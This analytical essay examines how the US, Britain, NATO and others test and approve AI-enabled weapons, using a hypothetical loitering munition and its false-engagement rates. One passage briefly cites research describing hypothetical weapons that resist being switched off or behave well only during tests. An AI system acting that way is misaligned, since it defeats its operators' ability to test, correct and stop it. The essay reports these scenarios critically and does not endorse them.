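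*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader process for the Pentagon. The top-level claim of every assurance case has the same form: within its defined scope, the system will achieve what its users intend without unacceptable risks, for as long as it exists. An assurance plan sets out how the programme will build the case and keep it valid. Developers choose their own risk assessment methods, and they can reuse existing safety and cybersecurity documents as evidence instead of repeating the tests.

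MIL-STD-882E counts unintended deaths, injuries and damage as harm. Kapusta and colleagues propose also counting undesirable effects on the mission, so a tank that escapes and a bus that the munition hits belong in the same case. The developers then have to defend their choice of threshold openly.

The framework also addresses weaknesses that fall between reviewers' responsibilities. A safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without knowing that a printed pattern can fool its camera, while a security team checks for ordinary software vulnerabilities but doesn't test altered images. A shared argument makes such gaps easier to see. The framework leaves the decision about how much risk is acceptable to the programme's requirements, policy and tolerance for risk.

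### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, requires hardware and software verification and validation, followed by realistic tests against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator selects the targets. The directive does not require an assurance case.

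The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews of an autonomous weapon. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second, before units receive the weapon. The reviewers look at the test results, safeguards, operator training and legal review.

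Weapons exempt from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised guns that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. The loitering munition would need both senior reviews if it attacked on its own, but probably neither if an operator had to approve each target. If operators deferred to the machine as readily as Skitka's students did, requiring their approval might prevent only about a third of the errors. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews when a military need is urgent. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* was written to add notification requirements for such waivers to federal law.

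After a change to the weapon, testers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not damaged any safety features. The 2012 version required them to look for new operating states and new transitions between them. This is a good way to find faults in software written by programmers. For example, if the munition's states are "searching", "attacking" and "aborting", a programmer who adds a fourth has plainly changed the weapon.

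Retraining the network doesn't change the three states or any of the transitions between them. The munition still goes from "searching" to "attacking" when the score exceeds 5, but different objects now get that score. Testing the states would therefore show no change. Testers can find out what the new network does only by repeating the recognition tests, and the directive leaves the extent of those tests to their judgement.

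### The overdue update

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and requires yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September. As of early November, the department does not appear to have published a new version, so it is unclear what will change in testing.

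NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair, although its general testing requirements also apply to weapons with AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. A vague definition can do more damage than a vague test, because whether senior officials review a weapon at all depends on how it is labeled.

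CSIS goes further and argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, even if a conventional missile does the damage. If the department agreed, a learned model on a headquarters server could need the same approval as one in a munition. This makes technical sense, because wrong coordinates are just as deadly whether they come from the server or the munition.

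The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security systems. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them to two White House officials. The methods will be published only "where appropriate", so even if they exist, people outside the government may be unable to judge them.

The memorandum's definitions of reliability and robustness are less helpful than they look. It defines reliability as a system's ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Taken literally, this means no munition with a failure rate above zero is reliable, and the memorandum gives no rate to use instead. Robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, so a munition approved for the desert should also behave tolerably over farmland. That aim is reasonable, but nobody can test everything outside a stated domain.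 A more realistic goal would be a munition that detects unfamiliar terrain and does not attack there.

One provision that bears directly on retraining requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a supplier could send a supposedly improved network to munitions in the field and invalidate all their earlier test results.

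### Advice for testers

The Pentagon has detailed advice on testing, but not a rule. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that test weapons during development. It assumes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because they are hard to predict and change quickly.

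The guidebook treats AI with handwritten rules as ordinary software and concentrates on machine learning. Its main remedy is to involve testers from the start, whereas previously they received a nearly finished weapon and a list of requirements. A tester who joins before data collection begins can ask which farm vehicles are in the plan. Adding vehicles at that stage takes a few days of filming, rather than the new network and 3,328 new flights needed later. Testers should also check that each requirement can be tested in practice. "At most one false engagement per million flights" is clear, but confirming it would take three million flights without a false engagement.

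The guidebook covers formal methods, such as the proofs that verifiers produce, in a separate section of the chapter. It presents them as a complement to physical tests, which fits the limits that the 2026 verification competition showed. Its summary says they allow "more precise validation". This slightly overstates what they can do, because a proof that software meets a requirement doesn't show that the requirement suits the real use.

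The guidebook also describes run-time assurance. This first edition leaves generative models and a fuller treatment of safety engineering for later editions.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up the approval of anti-drone weapons. Many of these weapons use learned components to find their targets, and the directive exempts some of them from senior review.

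The armed services can no longer repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, apparently a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a joint task force, JIATF-401, keeps a shared collection of hazard assessments and technical data for these reviews. ExecutiveGov adds that approvers must use existing test results from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat.

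If the Army and the Navy use the same gun in the same conditions, a second examination of the same evidence adds little, and the money could instead pay for tests in a new place.

The rule is harder to apply to a learned component. A retrained network is a different configuration in the ordinary sense, but only new tests can show whether it "creates a new risk". An official would therefore need the test results to decide whether the tests are necessary. The department could avoid this circularity by treating every change to the weights as material until a fixed set of recognition tests shows otherwise.

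"Use case" can be interpreted just as broadly. A gun has the same job whether it protects a desert airfield or a city airport, but the objects in the sky are very different. If both sites count as the same use case, a clean record in the desert will be accepted as sufficient evidence for the city too.

The memo also allows temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate "low or manageable risk". The MIL-STD-882E matrix never rates a hazard that can kill someone as low risk, so approval of a lethal weapon will usually depend on whether its risk is judged "manageable", a category the matrix does not include. A requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify the secretary's office.

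Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a new version of the guidance dated 5 November. It removes references to a deputy general counsel and routes completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. It also drops a line about a review before fielding that the deputy would have helped coordinate. Vincent reports no change to the rule on safety reviews.

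### What the audit found in practice

The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report gives rare evidence of how programmes follow such rules. According to KJZZ, four of the ten officials the auditors surveyed said their requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, though most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

These tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way an instruction is, so a project that ignored them may still have met every formal testing requirement. The sample is also small. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

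The answer about monitoring is nevertheless the most worrying. If nobody monitors a learned component after deployment, the military will not notice when the objects the component encounters begin to differ from those in its training data. The assurance framework makes approval conditional on continued checks, so the assurance case for an unmonitored system would lapse.

The blog post *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) gives further figures from the same audit. By April 2026 the department had completed about 55% of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, leaving 29 unfinished. Its target for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 was 76%. The post adds that the AI office counted completed tasks but did not measure whether responsible practices were in use. The objectives of DO-178C have a similar weakness.

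The Responsible AI Division has filled three of its ten posts, so it cannot check many assurance cases. If each of 300 projects produced one case and a reviewer needed a month for each (an invented figure), three people would take more than eight years. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing and define its oversight body's duties and meeting schedule more clearly. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

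### Britain, Europe and NATO

Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 contractually requires the supplier to make a safety case, which argues with evidence that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The supplier must also reduce each risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A companion, Defence Standard 00-55, covers software and programmable electronics. Neither standard prescribes a failure rate for target recognition, and both let suppliers use civil standards as part of their evidence.

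In peacetime, Britain's civilian workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as the highest risk an industry may impose on a member of the public. That limit makes sense for people who live near a factory or a missile test range, but it was not meant to cover people near a target.

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published a separate directive on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers systems from planning to disposal and requires each major defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI, whom a reviewer can question when a network fails. The directive does not appear to set an error rate, and its demand for reliable, robust systems has to be turned into measurable requirements in the safety case.

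European military aviation authorities have agreed on common airworthiness requirements, known as EMARs, through the European Defence Agency. These requirements are binding only in countries that have adopted them into their own rules. Airworthiness means that an aircraft is fit to fly without endangering its crew or people below. It doesn't cover what the aircraft attacks, so a drone that flies correctly to a bus and destroys it is still airworthy. The European Union's AI Act doesn't regulate this either, because it excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

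NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for well-defined uses and for testing for those uses throughout a system's life. In early 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard, which it hoped to finish that year. NATO does not appear to have published a standard that limits recognition errors. For now, a member state that buys an ally's munition must decide whether the ally's tests fit the places where the buyer intends to fight.

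### China, Israel and Ukraine

China publishes positions on autonomous weapons but very little about how it approves them. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, it described "unacceptable" weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn in use beyond human expectations. Hardly any weapon meets all five criteria. The loitering munition has an abort function and fixed weights, so it would fall outside the description even if it often hit the wrong vehicle.

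The only public accuracy figure from Israel comes from journalists and concerns a system that proposed targets, not a weapon. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that the military had approved Lavender, a program that marks people as suspected militants, after checking several hundred of its results by hand and finding 90% of them correct. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for analysts. If the report is right, one in ten of the people Lavender marked was marked wrongly. The munition, with its threshold set at the limit, gets about one attack in 940 wrong. This comparison makes the munition look better than it should, because its numbers are invented and tanks are easier to define than militants.

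Ukraine approves new weapons through codification, a procedure that gives a product an official stock number so that units can order it. The government simplified the procedure during the war. Public descriptions of it include no limit on false engagements. Since 2025 a state-backed programme, Brave1, has invited foreign companies to have their weapons tested in Ukraine.

Combat gives Ukraine evidence that no test range can, but that evidence is incomplete. An operator's video shows what a drone hit only if the radio link works. A neural network that takes over the final approach is most valuable when jamming cuts the link, which also cuts the video. The network's successes and mistakes are therefore hardest to count on the flights that matter most for judging it.

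### A civil standard for learned components

Civil aviation may supply the process for certifying machine learning that military standards lack. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly writing a process standard for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983, and it was still a draft in 2025. Even when finished, it will be useful for certification only if regulators accept it as a way to meet their rules.

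The drafts concentrate on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and on networks that stop learning before they enter service. The munition's detector meets both conditions. Developers must describe the learned component's operating domain, use that description to set requirements for the data, and trace the data to those requirements. They must also verify the network again after converting it for the aircraft's processor. This step matters for any munition that stores its network's weights as 8-bit numbers.

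The standard covers what existing documents leave out and does not replace them. Engineers still check the ordinary code under DO-178C and the electronics under a companion document, DO-254. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft covers random hardware faults, using methods from another SAE document, ARP4761.

Military programmes could use all this, as many already use DO-178C. The aviation limits would not apply, however, because a munition's designers must accept more missed targets each time they reduce false engagements.

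### Lawyers and diplomats

The United States has not joined the 1977 protocol that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, but its own policy requires such reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to these reviews, asks for technical evidence on a weapon's accuracy and reliability, and for a new review when a modification changes how the weapon works. Retraining a network may change a weapon in this way.

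The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reports that, under the counter-drone memo, lawyers should generally finish their review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The time limit matters less than what information counts as necessary. Ten days may be plenty if the lawyers insist on seeing the false-engagement rate in each operating domain, but even a year would not be enough to discover the problem with the harvesters if they accept a statement that the system passed its tests.

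At the United Nations in Geneva, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 and is due to report to a review conference in 2026. Recent drafts have included limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an attack. A monitor can enforce the limits on duration and area. More and more states want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but the debate is mainly about human control. The group's 2019 principles call for risk assessment and mitigation during design and testing but do not set a failure rate. A treaty that did set one would also need to specify the unit for measuring it.

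### Where the rules contain numbers

Several rules that apply to weapons or aircraft do contain a limit, always for a different kind of accident:

| Rule | What it limits | Limit | Random hardware faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-1316 | Arming before launch | 1 in 1 million per fuze | Included in the calculation |
| NATO's STANAG 4703, for drones up to 150 kg | Crashes that could kill | 0.0015 ÷ weight in kg, per flying hour (above 15 kg) | Included in the calculation |
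| Rules for large airliners | Failures that could destroy the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion per flying hour | Included in the calculation |
| Defence Standard 00-56 | No single event | None, but risks must be as low as reasonably practicable | Part of the hazard analysis |
| Directive 3000.09 | False engagements, in words | None | Hardware verification, without a rate |
| AMLAS | Errors of the learned component | Developers derive their own | Left to the safety process for the whole system |

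Engineers can calculate the limits in the first three rows largely from the measurable failure rates of parts. The airliner figure equals one FIT. These calculations account for systematic faults only through the care that developers take.

If the munition weighed 20 kg (another invented figure) and the NATO drone rule applied to it, the rule would allow at most 0.000075 dangerous crashes per flying hour, or 75,000 FIT. An inspector could reject the munition if motor failures made it fall on someone once in 10,000 hours, but would have no figure for rejecting its detector.

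## Should a weapon be used when the threshold cannot be shown?

An army at war may want to use the loitering munition before testers have completed the 2,995 clean flights needed to check its limit. Or testers may have completed the flights, but only over desert, when the fighting is in farmland. In either case, officials must approve, restrict or refuse the weapon without knowing whether it meets that limit.

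### The cost of waiting

US defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't do quite what people intend). He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. A later strategy for warships and Marine units makes the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

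The best argument for this position is that approval systems count the deaths caused by using a weapon but not those caused by delaying it. Investigators write a report if the munition hits a farmer, but if a tank kills soldiers because the munition is still being tested, nobody connects their deaths with the delay. Hegseth's November memo on counter-drone weapons addresses this imbalance. Vincent reports that it requires officials to record every delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction".

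Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more cautious before a Senate subcommittee on 19 May. According to Military Times, he said that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and that there would be "different risk levels". He did not say in the reported testimony that delay leads to deaths.

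The main objection is that Hegseth ranks two risks without measuring either. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the speed of adoption. That is slightly unfair, because the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact", but it includes no measure of wrong targets.

Officials could estimate whether using the munition untested would save more lives than waiting. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it makes one false engagement per 1,000 flights, and a 10% chance that a hidden fault raises this to 50. If the army flew it 1,000 times a month and each false engagement killed three people, using it untested would cause an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 false engagements a month, or about 18 deaths. If all lives count equally, waiting is better unless the munition would save more than 18 lives a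 month that the army's other weapons would not.

Some testing is usually possible even when a full test is not. Fifty-nine clean flights are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that causes a false engagement in one flight in 20, provided that the flights include whatever triggers the fault. A test range could complete these flights in a few days. The harm caused by delay is therefore a good reason to accept incomplete proof in wartime, but not to skip testing.

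### Certification instead of a ban

Cummings considers today's AI too unreliable for weapons but opposes a general ban, because the same technology runs in household devices and aircraft route planners. She also argues that weapons move too fast for people to supervise, so people must exercise control earlier, through "meaningful human certification" based on physical tests. *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) does, however, call for a moratorium on generative models in weapons until someone can model and predict their hallucinations.

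Her argument against a ban is only partly convincing. A treaty can prohibit a use without prohibiting the technology, as with chlorine, which is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon. But she is right that states may not comply, and she mentions the countries that never joined the Ottawa Convention against landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did join, but left in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia.

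Her own crash data provide the best objection to relying on certification. Developers of self-driving cars had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17% of the crashes she classified. The other 83% came from possible false detections and other people's unexpected actions, problems that emerged only on public roads. Few testers would have staged the 2023 accident in San Francisco in which another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

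These shares don't measure how much testing misses, since developers had probably fixed many of the problems they foresaw. A better measure would be the proportion of failures in service that had already appeared on a test range. If that proportion were high, even sceptics would have reason to trust a certificate. Cummings notes that airlines shared accident reports when they introduced more automation in the 1990s, while self-driving car companies do not share theirs. Armed forces would have to share their accident reports, at least with one another, before anyone could calculate the proportion.

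### A duty before the war

Theories of just war traditionally cover when a state may fight and how. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, apply them to how a state prepares for war. They argue that before deploying an AI-enabled weapon, a state must "rigorously test its safety and ...", because careless preparation makes unjust killing more likely. A soldier under fire can't check a neural network, so the duty to test it falls on the people who build and approve it.

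Under this duty, Regan and Davidovic accept some risk of failure, preferably in forms that do no harm. They favour gradual deployment, in which a weapon gets harder tasks as evidence accumulates, much as a hospital gives a junior doctor more responsibility over time. The munition might be used first over open desert, and over farmland only after new tests.

The most serious difficulty, which they raise themselves, is that a country that tests for two years may face a better-armed enemy if its rival does not do the same. Neither country can easily tell what the other is doing, because the important part of the weapon is software. They suggest that states publish their test procedures, allow outside observers and avoid talk of an arms race. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future".

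There is little evidence that publishing test procedures makes a rival more careful. If it did, longer testing would put a country at less of a disadvantage. A rival's recklessness can justify a shorter test, but it doesn't make the munition any better at recognising harvesters, and it can't justify ignorance of what the test would have shown.

### No human targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and the use of any autonomous weapon against people. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty against machines that target people, and Pakistan called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2013. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls such weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant".

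The technical case against using such a weapon is strongest when the targets are people. A tank has a typical shape, but a person with a rifle may be a soldier, a hunter or a guard. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is also no longer a lawful target. Often nobody could label a picture correctly without knowing what happened before and after it, so testers would have no correct answers to compare with the network's.

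Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that "even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably and harmfully". For example, if an army changes its uniforms, the network may misclassify its soldiers. Colijn and Podar want governments to regulate the classifiers, which is not the same as a ban. They also describe weapons that resist being switched off or behave well only during tests. These scenarios are hypothetical and hardly apply to a detector with fixed weights that only scores pictures.

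A ban on unpredictable weapons needs a definition of "unpredictable", and any definition depends on the missing threshold. A ban on targeting people is clearer, but it wouldn't protect a farmer in his harvester, because the munition targets vehicles. If a machine one day made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, the ban could also lead to more civilian deaths.

Some supporters of a ban object to unpredictability, and they might reconsider if testers repeatedly predicted a weapon's errors in new places. Others, like Guterres, find it repugnant for a machine to decide to kill a person. Test results would not change their minds, because their objection doesn't depend on an error rate.

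### Five seconds for the operator

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a compromise. It accepts that autonomy helps when there is a lot of data, decisions must be fast or radio links are jammed, but argues that a neural network's mistakes are most dangerous in those conditions, because people have the least chance to correct them.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defences that must respond faster. An operator watching one munition dive from 400 metres has about six seconds, which is barely enough to meet the requirement. An operator watching six munitions at once could not meet it.

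The proposed minimum is hard to defend. ARI derives it partly from a laboratory study of drivers, and argues elsewhere that operators can't properly assess and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less. ARI also says the Patriot operator in the Tornado shooting had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew fired despite having about twelve times the proposed minimum.

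A second case in the report supports human control, but only if operators understand the machine. After the Tornado shooting, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before the launchers fired. In April 2003, an officer ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution, and the system automatically attacked, shooting down an American F/A-18 and killing the pilot. A timer would have helped only if the officer had known that the order would start an attack.

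ARI's other proposal is more useful. Before awarding a contract, the military would require a document listing the system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses, such as "farmland during the harvest". But developers often finish training the network after they win the contract, so they would have to update the document with every version.

### What the weapon is compared with

Officials who fear delay compare the munition with soldiers fighting without it. Cummings compares it with a weapon that has passed proper tests. Regan and Davidovic compare it with the best available alternative, including a human. This last comparison is the most useful for deciding whether to use the munition, though the human error rate is mostly unknown.

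The case for using self-targeting drones early depends on how they compare with piloted ones. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. This is strong evidence that drones are effective, but people steer most of them, so it is weak evidence about software that chooses targets. A fair trial would use piloted and self-targeting drones on the same front and count the tanks and bystanders each kind hit. If the self-targeting drones destroyed many more tanks for each bystander harmed, the case for early use would be much stronger. If piloted drones did as well, little would be lost by waiting until the threshold could be shown.

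AI can also help people choose targets without launching attacks itself. The Straits Times reports that several targeting experts hope software could compare proposed targets with public maps and flag anomalies, such as a marked school, for a person to review. Such a check needs much less proof than a detector that launches attacks, because its false alarms only cause delay.

### Who bears the risk

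Soldiers bear most of the risk of waiting, while civilians and allied troops bear much of the risk of a false engagement, usually without a say in the decision. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He wrote a week after President Trump ordered an update to the directive on autonomous weapons.

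Gallego added that a host country might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore try to cause an accident by fooling a hastily approved weapon. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

If Gallego is right, counting only deaths understates the harm of a false engagement, because the United States could also lose the use of an airfield after an attack on a bus in an allied country. But his letter gives no example of this happening with an autonomous weapon, and longer reviews can also endanger the American troops he wants to protect. The two Patriot shootings show that the danger to allies and friendly pilots is real, but they don't show how host governments would react. One useful sign would be whether those governments still agreed to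 host the weapon after seeing its test results.

### One mistake in every copy

Suppose 100 gunners each see a harvester, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a tank. Now suppose 100 munitions that all run the same network each see a harvester. There is a 10% chance that the training left out harvesters, in which case every munition attacks, and a 90% chance that none does.

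| | Average number of mistakes | Chance of no mistakes | Chance of more than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gunners | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 100 munitions | 10 | 90% | 10% |

The averages are identical, but only the munitions have a serious chance of attacking 100 farmers in one day.

Self-driving cars have shown how many machines can fail in the same way. Cummings notes that Waymo recalled all its cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses. Physics Today's *Q&A* reports that during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped and waited for remote operators, causing gridlock. Human drivers also make mistakes in these situations, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once.

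Shared mistakes are also easier to find and correct. If the army sends five munitions first and checks their videos before launching the rest, the missing harvesters cause five false engagements instead of 100. Watching five gunners would reveal little about the other 95. This is a good argument for gradual deployment, but it fails if jamming cuts off the video or if the army needs all 100 munitions at once.

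The real contrast is smaller than the table suggests because gunners share training, orders and false intelligence. An army could show 100 gunners the same recordings and count how often they misjudge the same objects. If their mistakes overlapped almost as much as those of identical networks, the fleet argument would be much weaker. If the gunners' mistakes hardly overlapped, a cautious official should demand a lower average error rate from the munition than from the gunners.

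### Ships, missiles and drones

Michael's "different risk levels" make sense for some targets. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports two of his examples, machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that might hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. A mine-hunter that mistakes a rock for a mine will probably kill nobody. The interceptor is harder to judge because it could mistake a rocket launching astronauts for a missile.

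A limit on false engagements is easier to meet where there are fewer non-targets. Suppose the munition searches for warships over open sea and sees two non-targets per flight instead of 200. With the same bell curves, it could keep to one false engagement per 1,000 flights while missing 34 of 10,000 targets, compared with about 570 over land. Testers would still need 2,995 flights without a false engagement, because the limit per flight is unchanged. If mistakes destroyed only unmanned machines, officials might accept one false engagement per 100 flights, which would take 299 such flights to show.

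Missing a target can also do more harm in defence. If a ship's gun fails to fire at an incoming missile, the crew may die within seconds. That is a good reason to accept a lower threshold and more false alarms.

But there are often more non-targets in the sky than there seem to be. The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery in Kuwait both believed they were defending themselves against an attack, and they killed 292 people in friendly or civilian aircraft. Records of everything that flies past a defended site would show how many non-targets its guns are likely to encounter. If those records include airliners, approval should depend on keeping airliners out of range or on having an operator switch the guns to manual control before one arrives.
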